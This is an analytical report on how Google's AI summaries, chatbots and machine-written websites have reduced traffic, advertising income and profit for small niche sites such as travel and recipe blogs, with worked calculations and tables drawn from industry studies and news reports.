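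The 40% is an average, so some losses will be larger. A search for the date of the next full moon may produce almost no clicks once the answer is on the page. In the experiment, even the first result lost only about half its clicks when a summary appeared above it, but Seer's 2026 figures suggest that some sites could lose more. For every million impressions on informational queries, its clients received about 33,500 clicks when there was no summary, 20,743 when the summary cited them and 9,445 when it didn't. If summaries caused the whole gap between the first and last figures, a site that Google never cites could lose about 72% of its visits from such searches. They probably didn't, since the queries in the last group may have attracted fewer clicks anyway, and better-known brands may be cited and clicked more often.

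The calculation isolates only the effect of AI Overviews, so the remaining loss may include the effects of chatbots and machine-written competitors.

If Chartbeat's 60% fall for small publishers covers two years, as Axios reports, the first losses from the September 2023 update came too early to explain it, though the March 2024 update and later ones could. With the average mix of searches, AI summaries would account for a loss of about 16%. To reach 60%, other causes would have to remove about half of the remaining visits.

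The check is stricter for Dangerous Business when it accounts for the date AI Overviews launched. The blog's owner blames the 2023 and 2024 updates, Reddit and AI Overviews together. AI Overviews were generally available for about 63% of 2024. Assuming steady traffic and the average effect, the blog's Google visits for the year would have fallen by about 25% if every Google search that led to it had shown an AI Overview from the first day. They fell by 33%. With the average mix of searches, the expected fall is only 10%. The September 2023 update probably explains a good part of the rest, because it lowered many travel blogs' rankings for all of 2024 but for less than a third of 2023.

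By contrast, UCLA Anderson Review attributes the decline of another travel blog, The Planet D, to AI Overviews because the blog lost half its traffic in 2024, shortly after they launched. The timing suggests a link, but the average effect is too small to explain a loss of half of all visits, even if every visit had come from a search with a summary.

### Data that can separate the causes

An owner who wants to know why a particular site lost traffic can start with Google Search Console, a free tool that shows the site's clicks, impressions and average position in the results for each query. Different causes tend to change these figures in different ways.

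| Cause | Average position | Impressions | Click rate at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking update | Worse, starting near the rollout dates | Usually fewer | Little change |
| Forums or brands moving up | Worse, often by a few places | Similar or fewer | Little change |
| AI summary | Little change | Little change | Lower on queries with a summary |
| Fewer searches on the subject | Little change | Fewer | Little change |
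| Fewer links on social networks | No change | No change | No change |

Suppose the baking site used to get 48,000 search visits a month from 1.2 million impressions, a click rate of 4%. It now gets 19,200 visits from 800,000 impressions, a rate of 2.4%. Search visits have fallen by 60%, but the lower click rate explains only part of that, because impressions have also fallen by a third. The owner should next check whether the site lost those impressions on queries where it now ranks lower or on queries that fewer people search for.

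A drop in ranking can also lower the click rate, because a page in sixth place gets fewer clicks per impression than one in second. To rule this out, the owner can compare only queries where the page's position hasn't changed, and split them by whether Google shows a summary. If the click rate fell by 50% on queries with a summary and by 20% on the others, the summaries probably account for a fall of about 37.5% (1 − 0.5/0.8). This is the same reasoning as in the Wikipedia study, which compared languages instead of queries.

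Search Console data isn't enough to estimate how much of the loss is due to AI answers, because the owner also needs to know which queries showed an AI summary each month. Some rank-tracking services record this, or the owner can check a few dozen important queries by hand each month. Today's results are a poor guide to earlier months, since Google may have added a summary only last week.

The click rate can fall without a loss of visits. Seer's clients went from 15.8 million impressions in AI summaries in September 2025 to 33.1 million in October. Their clicks hardly changed, at about 400,000, so their click rate fell by about half.

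Search Console keeps only about 16 months of data, so an owner who didn't save the figures for 2023 and 2024 can no longer tell whether the site fell in the search results or kept its position and lost clicks. The owner can still use ordinary visitor statistics to see whether the decline began in September 2023, in March 2024 or after the summaries launched.

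## How lost visits become lost income

Advertising income is page views multiplied by RPM, so an owner who publishes the fall in both traffic and advertising income also reveals what happened to RPM:

change in RPM = (1 − fall in income) / (1 − fall in page views) − 1

If income falls by a smaller percentage than page views, average income per page view rises. Few site owners publish both figures, and two often-quoted cases are harder to interpret than they seem.

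### Two sites with figures for traffic and income

Charleston Crafted is a home improvement site run by Morgan McBride. Its Google traffic fell by more than 70% within about a month in spring 2024, and its display advertising revenue fell 65% over the following year, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Star, *Google AI search shift leaves website makers feeling ‘betrayed’* (2025). Putting those numbers into the formula gives a 17% rise in RPM (0.35 / 0.30 = 1.17).

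But the 70% covers only visits from Google, while the advertising revenue comes from all the site's readers. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* describes the loss as 70% of all traffic, which makes the two figures look comparable. The result depends on how much of the site's traffic came from Google, which McBride didn't say. The table assumes that visits from elsewhere held steady.

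| Google's share of visits before the fall | Fall in all visits | Implied change in advertising income per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | −40% |
| 75% | 53% | −26% |
| 90% | 63% | −5% |
| 100% | 70% | +17% |

Income per visit would have risen only if Google had supplied more than about 93% of the visits. The traffic figure also describes a drop within about a month, while the revenue figure covers a year. McBride lost a great deal of income, but the case can't show whether RPM rose or fell.

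The owner of the travel blog Dangerous Business reports in a post that the site lost "roughly 40%" of its traffic and 34% of its advertising income in 2024. Those figures would mean that advertising income per visit rose by about 10%. But the visit counts in the same post imply that total visits fell by only about a third, in which case income per visit hardly changed.

Both could be right if the 40% refers to page views. Readers would then have opened about 10% fewer pages per visit, and each page view would have earned 10% more. But the owner describes the 40% as the loss on "this site alone", so the advertising income may come partly from other sites. The income figure also depends on when the owner measured it, since a couple of months earlier income was down 42% from the previous year. It seems safest to conclude that income and visits both fell by about a third.

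### What raises or lowers RPM

RPM depends on how many advertisements a page shows, what each one sells for and how much the advertising manager keeps. If each page on the baking site shows five advertisements that sell for an average of $5 per thousand views, and the manager keeps 20%, the RPM is $20.

An owner who is losing traffic can raise RPM by adding advertising slots. If RPM holds steady after visits fall, the pages may therefore have become more crowded with ads, which could put off the remaining readers. The extra ads may also put the site's search ranking at risk, since Ray found intrusive advertising on many of the sites that Google's updates had pushed down.

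RPM also depends on where readers live. Advertisers usually pay more to reach Americans than to reach people in most other countries, and AI Overviews launched first in the US, so a site that lost mainly American visits would see its RPM fall. Advertisers also tend to spend most before Christmas and cut back in January, so comparing December with January can mislead an owner.

Google claims that it now sends "higher quality" clicks, which would suggest a rising RPM, since people who stay longer usually see more advertisements. Helen Havlak, publisher of the technology site The Verge, says the site's internal data don't support the claim, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). Her account agrees with Agarwal and Sen's findings on visit length, though neither source measured RPM directly.

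### Advertising prices in 2025 and 2026

Changes in the advertising market can move many sites' RPM at once. Alphabet, Google's parent company, places advertisements on other companies' websites and apps through a business it calls Google Network. Alphabet reported that the average price of these advertisements was 14% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the number shown was 14% lower, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). For the first nine months of the year, the price was 11% higher and the number shown was 11% lower.

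A 14% fall in the number of advertisements and a 14% rise in their price would together reduce income by about 2% (0.86 × 1.14 = 0.98). Google Network's revenue instead rose by 1.4%, so it presumably includes income that these two measures leave out.

A given site's RPM may not have risen by 14%. The average price goes up when cheap advertisements disappear, even if no advertiser pays more. Suppose 50 advertisements sell at $1 per thousand and 50 at $3, for an average of $2. If 20 of the cheap ones disappear, the average rises to $2.25. The 14% figure also mixes websites with phone apps. Rijo notes that AdMob, Google's service for apps, was growing while AdSense, its service for websites, was shrinking.

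Even if the whole increase had reached the baking site, it would have offset a loss of only about 12% of page views. With 36% fewer page views, advertising income would still have fallen by 27%.

There is less evidence for 2025. Google Network's revenue fell by almost $200 million in the third quarter, to nearly $7.4 billion, according to AdExchanger's *Google Shakes Off Its Troubles And Outperforms On Revenue Yet Again*. The drop could reflect lower ad prices, fewer ads or both.

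Demand for advertising is strong. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, raised its forecast for US advertising growth in 2026 to 12.3%, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon starts selling ads inside ChatGPT to its own advertisers*. But some of the new money will go to places like ChatGPT instead of independent websites.

A US court ruling could also affect ad prices. On 2 September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered Google to change how it runs advertising auctions, according to *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (Rijo, 2026). The order ends Google's "first look" and "last look", which gave its exchange an advantage over rival bidders. It also ends the pricing rules that stopped sites from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for others. More competition could raise RPM, but the order came too late to explain the price increases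 reported for the third quarter.

### Why profit falls faster than income

Many of a site's costs stay the same when its readers leave. The owner still pays for hosting, photography and any staff, so the whole loss of income comes out of profit:

fall in profit = fall in income × income / (income − fixed costs)

Suppose the baking site, which earns $2,800 a month, has fixed costs of $1,200, leaving a profit of $1,600. As before, RPM and commissions per page view don't change, and every member keeps paying.

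| Page views lost | Monthly income | Fall in income | Monthly profit | Fall in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,800 | none | $1,600 | none |
| 36% | $1,900 | 32% | $700 | 56% |
| 50% | $1,550 | 45% | $350 | 78% |
| 70% | $1,050 | 63% | −$150 | more than all of it |

The profit is also the owner's pay. An owner who works 60 hours a month on the site earns about $27 an hour at the start and less than $6 after losing half the page views. Many people would stop running the site at that point, even though it still makes a profit.

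Owners can cut these costs, but often slowly, and a site that loses its photographer or second writer publishes less and may attract even fewer readers. The discussion site MetaFilter (2014) faced this problem long before AI answers, after its traffic from Google declined. Its revenue had fallen to the level of 2007, when it had three staff, but it now had eight and had to cut jobs to stay solvent.

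### The Planet D and other closures

The travel blog The Planet D had similar commitments on a larger scale. According to Google's promotional profile *The Planet D*, the business had grown to over a million monthly visitors and a seven-figure income from advertising, commissions and partnerships. Its founders, Dave Bouskill and Debra Corbeil, employed an editor, several writers and a technical manager.

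Published accounts put the blog's traffic loss at either half or 90%, figures that Bloomberg reported for different stages of the same decline. Traffic fell by half in the first few months after AI Overviews launched in May 2024. It kept falling, the couple laid off staff, and they stopped updating the blog when traffic was 90% below its earlier level. Going from half the earlier traffic to a tenth is a further drop of 80%. AdExchanger reports a further drop of 90% after the layoffs, which would make the total loss 95% (1 − 0.5 × 0.1), but Bloomberg's wording doesn't support that.

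AI summaries alone are even less likely to explain a loss of 90% than the earlier loss of half. Google once supplied 90% of the blog's visits, so if visits from other sources had held steady, Google would have had to stop sending visitors entirely. The blog must have lost most of its search ranking, many of its other readers, or some of both.

Bloomberg adds that revenue fell "almost as much" as traffic. That is too imprecise to show how much income per visit changed, because with so little traffic left, a small difference in revenue has a large effect. Each remaining visit earned 20% more than before if revenue fell by 88%, but 50% more if it fell by 85%.

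The Planet D's founders moved their efforts to YouTube but left the blog online, although Michigan Public says it "shut down". In an undated blog post titled *The World Has Changed*, they promise more travel guides and more coverage of politics and climate change, but they don't mention Google or lost income.

Other owners have stopped publishing or expect to. In October 2024 Google invited about 20 website owners to its headquarters to discuss their lost traffic, and at least three of their sites had closed by the following April, according to The Star. Mike Hardaker, who runs the outdoor equipment site Mountain Weekly News, grossed $250,000 in 2023 and was relying on a food bank by the time of the meeting. The owner of All About Berlin, a guide to living in the city, said in summer 2026 that the site would not survive into 2027 at its current pace, according to The Ringer (2026).

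The travel site GoNomad stopped publishing new stories after 24 years. One reader's letter in its *Readers Reacted When We Said Goodbye* refers to "Google's AI messing things up", but that is weak evidence of why it stopped. In Nomadic Matt's *AI, Search, and the Travel Creator*, an established travel blogger reports a 50% loss of search traffic and says many other bloggers have given up and are looking for jobs.

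These cases are a poor guide to how common such losses are. An owner who has lost 80% of a business has more reason to talk to a reporter than one who has lost 5%. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sites lose 10% of their income and the other 100 lose 80%, for an average of 17%. If one in 100 owners in the first group and one in ten in the second speak publicly, the average loss among those who speak is 47%. The Google meeting was also unrepresentative of small sites, since Hardaker said most of those present had struggled for more than a year. Owners who gave up early are harder to find and interview, which may bias the cases in the opposite direction.

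Google made a version of this objection, telling Bloomberg that generalising from individual examples was misleading. Bloomberg had also asked Similarweb to examine 67 small and medium-sized sites over two years. Average traffic fell in all four subjects covered (travel, cooking, home improvement, and fashion and lifestyle), and it fell most in travel. Google disputed these findings too. A sample like this is better evidence than interviews, but 67 sites are few and the period includes the ranking updates of 2023 and 2024.

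### Raptive's forecasts

Before AI Overviews launched, Raptive estimated that they could cut website visits by up to 25% and cost the industry $2 billion a year in advertising revenue. Shortly after the launch, its chief innovation officer, Marc McCollum, called that estimate "maybe [on the] very low end", according to Digiday's *Why publishers fear traffic, ad declines from Google’s AI-generated search results*. In April 2025, Raptive still forecast an eventual loss of 25% but said the effect on its clients so far had been "less pronounced", because Google was still adding summaries to more searches.

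The forecast of lost visits is plausible for some sites. A site that gets 75% of its visits from search would lose 25% of all its visits if its search visits fell by a third, which is close to the 32% fall estimated earlier for questions beginning with "how". With the average mix of searches, for which the estimated fall is 16%, the same site would lose only 12% of its visits.

The $2 billion figure is harder to check. If revenue falls in proportion to visits, a 25% loss worth $2 billion means the affected sites earned $8 billion a year between them. Higher advertising prices would reduce the dollar loss.

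Raptive had 5,700 clients by 2025, so it has detailed records of both visits and income. It doesn't seem to have published a measured loss for its whole network to compare with the forecast. It also has an interest in a high estimate, because several hundred of its largest clients have agreed to let it negotiate with Google and other technology companies on their behalf. Kyle Byers, Semrush's director of growth marketing, was more optimistic in 2024. He expected a smaller effect than many feared and thought that links in the summaries might even increase traffic on average.

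Raptive has also estimated that visits to food blogs would fall by half if Google fully introduced a feature that summarises recipes in the search results. Google was paying the bloggers who took part in a trial, but McCollum said the payments came nowhere near covering their lost advertising revenue.

### Advertising on cited pages and Google's own revenue

To find out how many sites have advertising income at stake, Xu and colleagues used ad-blocker filter rules to check the pages cited in AI Overviews for ads. They found ads on 50.6% of the pages. This figure is a minimum, because their program didn't examine pages on social and video platforms and counted them all as having no ads. Excluding those pages raises the share to 59%.

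| Subject | Cited pages | With advertising | With advertising, leaving out social and video platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and leisure | 4,067 | 63% | 71% |
| Food and drink | 561 | 58% | 71% |
| Travel and transport | 290 | 27% | 34% |
| All subjects | 61,212 | 51% | 59% |

Most of the cited pages about hobbies and food therefore earn money when someone opens them. The travel figure comes from 23 summaries, and a page without display advertising may still depend on visitors for bookings or commissions. The study didn't measure how many visits these sites lost.

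Google's search advertisements can appear beside a summary, but Xu and colleagues found them on only 164 of the 7,583 results pages with a summary, and above the summary on 39 of those. They didn't record advertisements on pages without a summary, so they can't say whether those pages had more. Few trending searches are about buying something, which probably explains the low numbers. Agarwal and Sen found no change in advertising clicks, which is better evidence that the summaries do little harm to Google's advertising.

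Google's accounts show that its two kinds of advertising have fared differently. The second-quarter figures for 2026 come from PPC Land (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from Abu-Fadel (2026), *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*.

| Quarter | Search and related revenue | Change on the year | Google Network revenue | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
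| Second quarter of 2026 | $63.3 billion | +17% | $7.3 billion | −1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $63.35 billion | +12% | $7.45 billion | +1.4% |

In the third quarter, people clicked on 8% more of Google's own advertisements and advertisers paid 4% more per click, together accounting for the 12% growth. Google earned about $8.50 from Search for every dollar from Google Network, up from about $7.70 a year earlier. This ratio does not directly measure what AI answers cost small sites, because Google Network includes large publishers and phone apps, and many sites also sell advertising through other companies.

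AI answers have also slowed Google's own growth. Its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told analysts that the relatively small amount of advertising in AI Mode contributed to the slowdown in Search revenue, Abu-Fadel reports. Google is responding by extending ads in AI Mode to ten more markets, according to *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%* (Rijo, 2026).

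## Machine-written competitors and readers' preference for human writing

Machine-written pages compete with a niche site for the same searches, social media feeds and advertising budgets, but they need far fewer readers to make a profit. An article breaks even when its advertising covers the cost of producing it:

page views needed = 1,000 × cost of the article / RPM

Suppose the owner of the baking site spends $200 in time and ingredients testing and photographing a loaf. At an RPM of $20, the article needs 10,000 page views to cover that. A machine-written article that costs 10 cents needs only five page views to cover its cost. Its publisher can make money answering questions that too few people ask to justify a day's baking, and can afford to publish thousands of articles that hardly anyone reads.

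### What cheap writing does to income per page

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models a platform where people can make something by hand at a cost or have AI generate it for nothing. Each item earns:

income per item = (1 − γ) × (*p* / *q*)^α

Here *p* is the level of interest in the subject, *q* is the amount of material about it, γ is the platform's share of the revenue, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the number of pages about flat loaves quadruples while interest stays the same, each page earns half as much as before.

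In the model, people keep working by hand only if their income minus their costs is at least what an AI-generated item would earn on average. Most switch to AI. Some subjects fill up with generated material, while some niches end up with too little, which keeps income per item higher there. This could help specialist sites, but the result depends on the assumption that people who use AI don't choose the subject of what it generates.

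*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) identified 18 machine-written sites, on subjects such as recipes and home life, whose advertising income all went to one AdSense account. Each site covered one narrow topic, such as eggs, had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts, and credited every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Covering a narrow subject therefore gives a small site little protection from machine-written competitors if enough people search for that subject.

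### How much of the web AI now writes

Estimates of the AI-written share of the web range from about a tenth to three quarters, largely because researchers count different things. Law's *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025) counts new pages with any AI text. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* counts only new articles that AI mostly wrote. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) samples newly archived websites and includes AI-assisted text.

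Other researchers studied both old and new web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) uses 490,000 English pages from the same archive.

| What the researchers counted | Period | Share | Source |
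|---|---|---|---|
| New pages with any AI text | April 2025 | 74% | Law (2025) |
| New English articles written mostly by AI | First quarter of 2026 | 50% | Graphite |
| New websites, AI-written or AI-assisted | First half of 2025 | about 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| All English-only pages, AI-written or AI-edited | August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| All pages in any language, AI-written or AI-edited | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
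| New sites consisting mostly of AI text | January to July 2026 | 21% | He and Govindan |
| All English pages with signs of AI authorship | July 2026 | about 10% | Pew |

The gap between 33% and 10% for English pages is surprising, since both teams used the same archive and a free version of the same detector, Pangram. Visokay and colleagues corrected for pages the detector missed and analysed only the main text of pages with at least 500 characters. Pew ran the detector on all the text in each page's body, where menus and other standard text may have diluted the signs of AI. Pew found a share of 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carried a date.

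Some detectors, such as Pangram, learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Both kinds make mistakes, and the basic correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

Graphite averaged the results of three commercial AI detectors. In its tests, this method wrongly flagged about 1.7% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written and missed about 1.1% of articles Graphite had generated with three recent models. Correcting for these errors lowers its estimate of the AI-written share only slightly, from 49.9% to 49.6%. If the detectors instead missed 20% of AI articles, the true share would be 62%.

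Some detectors miss text from newer models. He and Govindan's method, which runs the detector Binoculars on 15 pages from each site, wrongly flagged only about 0.12% of human-written sites. But it missed all 67 sites that the researchers built in September 2026 with the updated AI tool from the website company Wix, so their 21% figure is a minimum. The commercial version of Pangram, one of the three detectors Graphite used, identified all 67.

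Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. That plateau is probably real for unedited AI articles, but Graphite did not test drafts that a person had edited. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before. The share of all pages can keep rising while the share of new articles is flat, because new pages contain more AI text than old ones. This doesn't explain the acceleration as easily, but the acceleration may come from the edited text and non-article pages that Visokay and colleagues also count.

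AI text is most common on little-known sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by the number and importance of the sites that link to them. AI had written or edited 27.5% of pages in the lowest-ranked group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and 11.6% in the highest-ranked group.

### Whether machine-written pages win search traffic

AI-written articles do not harm a baking site if Google never shows them. Law (2026), in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content*, examined the top ten results for 100,000 searches in June 2026 to find out how many such articles rank. About 150,000 of the pages had enough text for Ahrefs' own detector to analyze. Pages with at least 80% AI text held 8.4% of first places, and their share rose gradually to 11.7% of tenth places.

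These shares add up to about one page per search across the ten positions. In the top three positions, which get most of the clicks, the share is 9%. If clicks depended only on position, removing all these pages would give the remaining sites about 10% more clicks (1 / 0.91 = 1.10). This is a rough estimate of the effect of machine-written pages on other sites in an average search, and it is much smaller than the loss from an AI Overview on searches that show one. The estimate is probably too high, because some of these pages belong to sites that would otherwise have published human-written ones. But competition could be much heavier than average on popular subjects such as recipes.

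Graphite's studies also suggest that AI pages are a minority in Google. *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reports that they make up 14% of ranking articles and 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cite. Graphite contrasts this with their much larger share of new articles, but the comparison exaggerates their disadvantage because many ranking articles are older than ChatGPT. *AI Content & Search* finds that purely AI-written pages make up about 3% of organic results overall and 8% in commerce. The commerce figure matters to sites that depend on affiliate income from product reviews.

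Microsoft's Bing seems to filter mostly machine-written sites less. In 2025, He and Govindan searched it for 10,000 how-to questions taken from wikiHow titles. For 43.8% of the questions, at least one of the top ten results came from a mostly machine-written site. These sites ranked only slightly lower than others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

Machine-written pages also do worse in Google on other measures. Law found that Google had indexed at least 40% of pages with very high AI content and 49% of those with little. Pages with less than half of their text written by AI received two to three times as many impressions as the rest. An earlier Ahrefs study had found practically no correlation (0.011) between AI text and ranking, but Search Engine Journal notes that the two studies used different samples.

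None of this shows that Google penalises writing because it is AI-generated. Google says it objects to pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person or a machine writes them. Law thinks AI pages do worse because they tend to repeat common knowledge and contain more mistakes. They may also belong to newer sites with fewer links, which would do poorly with human-written articles too.

Allaham and Diakopoulos' *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that four AI search engines cited machine-written pages when answering questions about politics, health and the environment. Machine-written pages can therefore displace human-written ones as cited sources as well as in search results.

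Machine-written sites usually try to earn money from a single visit. He and Govindan found newsletters or other audience-building tools on 2.3% of them, compared with 7.1% of other sites, and subscription or donation links on 3.1%, compared with 8.6%. They also use AdSense more often than other sites, and ad-management companies such as Mediavine and Raptive less often. Because few of them have audience-building tools, they compete less strongly for a site's direct audience than for its search visits.

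More pages also mean more advertising space, which could push prices down. There is no clear sign of that so far, since the average price of Google Network's ads rose in 2026 while the number shown fell.

### Recipes on Pinterest and Facebook

A cook usually can't tell whether a recipe works until after buying the ingredients, so an untested recipe can attract as many visitors as a good one. In *Baker beware*, a CNN report from December 2025, Goodman describes spending about five hours on chocolate acorns from a recipe found on Pinterest. The biscuits for the caps were too small. The site's owner was supposedly a pastry chef called Anna Kelly, but her nephew called her "Aunt Sarah" in the text. Her photograph also appeared on a second site, which described her as self-taught. Neither Kelly nor her recipes appear to be real.

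Such sites take little work to produce. Defector's *Glossy, Gunky, and Ready in Minutes* describes a tutorial in which the publisher asks ChatGPT for ideas and passes them to a second program, which generates dozens of Thanksgiving recipes and pictures within minutes. Other publishers copy dishes from popular posts on Facebook and Pinterest. Tom Critchlow of Raptive told Goodman that one person may run hundreds of these sites. Raptive puts average earnings at $30 to $50 per thousand page views, and a fake recipe can earn as much per view as a tested one.

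In the United States, copyright generally doesn't protect a recipe's list of ingredients or the basic steps of its method, though it can protect the photographs and the writing around the recipe. The author may therefore have little legal claim against someone who rewrites the instructions and generates a new picture. Some food bloggers have found AI-run sites that copied everything they had published, with reworded instructions, altered photographs and artificial pictures of their families, according to Search Engine Land's *Google and AI slop are ruining Thanksgiving for food bloggers*, which relays a November 2025 Bloomberg report.

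Pinterest labels AI images and lets users filter them out. But in an audit by the publication Indicator, it labelled only 55% of the AI-generated test posts, which was still the best result of the platforms tested. If half the pictures in a cook's feed were AI-generated and the filter removed 55% of those, AI pictures would still make up 31% of what remained (22.5 / 72.5). Critchlow and Adam Gallagher, who runs the recipe site Inspired Taste with his wife Joanne, said they had tried the filter and noticed no difference. Pinterest said the tool was new and would improve.

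### Blended recipes in AI answers

The same bloggers also criticize Google's summaries. Gallagher says Google combines Inspired Taste's ingredients with instructions from other sites, and calls the results "Frankenstein recipes". Another blogger, Eb Gargano, objected to a summary that gave a baking time of three to four hours for a six-inch Christmas cake, which would burn it.

This can happen even when the reader asks for a particular site. In a January 2026 NPR interview, carried by WMKY as *Adam Gallagher of food blog Inspired Taste discusses the dangers of AI-recipe* (2026), Gallagher said that people who ask ChatGPT for Inspired Taste's hummus get a full recipe presented as the site's own, often with errors. When he warned readers about this, many hadn't known, and some suspected it was why a dish had recently gone wrong. Searches for a site by name otherwise seem fairly safe from AI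 answers, but if a chatbot answers in the site's name, even a loyal reader may never reach the site and may blame it for the chatbot's errors.

Many of the food bloggers in Bloomberg's report said their Google traffic had fallen by 30% to 80%. Carrie Forrest of Clean Eating Kitchen reported losing 80% of both her traffic and revenue in two years and laid off her team. Fake recipes on Pinterest can't explain a fall in Google traffic, and AI summaries alone are unlikely to explain the largest losses. Nobody seems to have measured how many visits recipe sites have lost to fakes on social media.

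The Gallaghers think the fakes do less harm to established sites like theirs, because many of their readers visit directly. They worry more about new food bloggers, who depend on search and social media to find their first readers. That seems plausible, though bloggers who gave up before they had an audience are hard to count.

### Whether readers can recognise AI writing

Goodman is an experienced baker and still missed the signs. He and Govindan cite research showing that people are unreliable at spotting machine-written text. Readers choosing from search results have even less to go on, because they see only a title and a line or two from each page.

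Readers who don't know that a machine wrote something often respond to it much as they would to human work. He and Govindan cite a study of a question-and-answer site where people reacted similarly to AI-written and human-written answers. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) reviews several experiments with similar results. In one, from 2019, customers responded to a sales chatbot about as well as to human sales staff until they learned it was a bot. In another, from 2024, AI-written messages made people feel more "heard".

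These findings show how people react to the writing, but don't establish that it is equally good. Dolezal and colleagues compared the texts themselves and found that AI-written or AI-assisted websites resembled one another in meaning 33% more than other websites did. Their average score for positive sentiment was also about twice as high. The study found no significant evidence that factual accuracy or variety of style declined as AI text spread, but with only 33 monthly samples, it could have missed a modest decline. Checking individual facts may also miss problems in an untested recipe, which can produce biscuits that don't fit together even when every sentence sounds reasonable.

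### What a label changes

People often respond less favourably when told that AI was involved. In the chatbot experiment, purchases fell significantly once customers knew they were dealing with a machine. This is the strongest evidence in Wu and colleagues' review because it measures what people bought, though buying from a sales agent is very different from choosing a free recipe. The people who felt heard by AI-written messages felt less heard when they learned that AI had written them.

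The effect depends on how the publisher used AI. In experiments by Brüns and Meißner (2024), summarised by Wu and colleagues, people reacted badly to brands that disclosed AI use, mainly because the brands seemed less authentic. The reaction was stronger when AI had replaced human work entirely and weaker when AI was described as an assistant. A study of cloned voices found that disclosure doesn't always reduce trust. None of these results can be converted into a percentage change in a recipe site's clicks or memberships.

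Labels can affect readers' choices only if publishers use them, and many have a reason not to. Wu and colleagues model this decision. In a simplified version, hiding AI use pays if:

loss from a label > chance of being caught × loss if caught

If an AI label reduces engagement with a publisher's content by 20%, and hiding AI use carries a 30% chance of a penalty that reduces it by 50%, then hiding AI use reduces engagement by only 15% on average, and the publisher is better off not disclosing it. Publishers of fake recipe sites have even less to lose, since they can abandon an exposed site and start another.

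### From a preference to a visit

Surveys show widespread unease about AI writing. In Dolezal and colleagues' survey of US adults, 83% leaned towards agreeing that individual writing styles are disappearing in favour of a generic voice. But this is a belief about the internet, and doesn't show which pages people choose when they want to know, for example, why their loaf is flat.

Most readers can prefer human writing without that having much effect on traffic, because the preference leads to a visit only when a reader comes across a human-written page and recognises it as one. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of readers prefer a human-written recipe, 40% of those see one alongside a machine-written alternative, and a quarter of those can tell which is which before clicking. Then only 8% of readers choose a page because a person wrote it (0.80 × 0.40 × 0.25).

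Publishers of fake sites also copy the signs that readers look for. "Anna Kelly" had a portrait, a professional history and fond memories of a grandmother's baking. A language model can easily write a first-person story, so the story alone doesn't prove that anyone baked the loaf. Signs that depend on other people are harder to fake convincingly. Goodman later noticed that the acorn recipe had no ratings or comments and that the site's social media accounts had few or no followers, though a new but genuine blog may look the same.

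Readers fooled by a fake don't necessarily switch to a human-written website. Goodman instead gained a new appreciation for printed cookbooks. Joanne Gallagher fears that people who can no longer tell good recipes from bad ones will stop looking for recipes online, which would also hurt honest sites.

People also differ in how much they mind machine-written content. In Dolezal and colleagues' survey, 88% of infrequent AI users with an opinion believed in the harms they were asked about, compared with 76% of regular users. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI summaries reduced clicks to websites more among people who were comfortable with AI tools. Small sites may therefore be losing readers fastest among those who care least about who wrote the page.

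A reader who already knows and trusts a site avoids most of these problems by going straight to it. A preference for human writing is therefore more likely to help a site keep existing readers than gain new ones through search.

### Small publishers that use AI themselves

Many machine-written pages come from sites that people used to write. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from before and after ChatGPT's launch. On 14% of them, the later pages looked clearly more machine-written. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a change. One site about employee benefits kept the same author's name and subjects, but its later posts were shorter and more formulaic.

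Small news publishers use AI too. Visokay and colleagues describe an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. The audit detected AI use in about 9% of the articles, mostly at small local outlets.

Money isn't always the motive for running a machine-written site. In their archive sample, He and Govindan found no clear financial incentive on 13.8% of the mostly machine-written publishing sites. These included blogs on bird care, gemstones and board-game rules, each with a single named author. A hobbyist may want a website without having to write it.

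Owners who switch to AI tend to publish much more. Among established sites in Bing's results, the typical site that was now mostly machine-written had 2.3 times as many new pages captured by the Internet Archive after ChatGPT's launch as before. For other sites, the ratio was 0.7. This doesn't show that switching is profitable, because the sample excludes sites that switched and then disappeared from Bing's results.

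Law's figures give a rough idea of what an owner might gain from the extra output. If mostly AI-written pages get a third to half as many impressions as other pages, an owner who triples output by switching to AI gets between 0 and 50% more impressions. Impressions aren't visits, and the difference in impressions may reflect the kinds of sites that use AI. Many thin pages could also lower the ranking of the site's good ones. The search consultants Lily Ray and Glenn Gabe have shown examples of sites that grew quickly with mass-produced AI articles and then lost most of their search traffic within months. Law found no such general collapse over two periods of five to seven months, but the data covered only pages that were still online.

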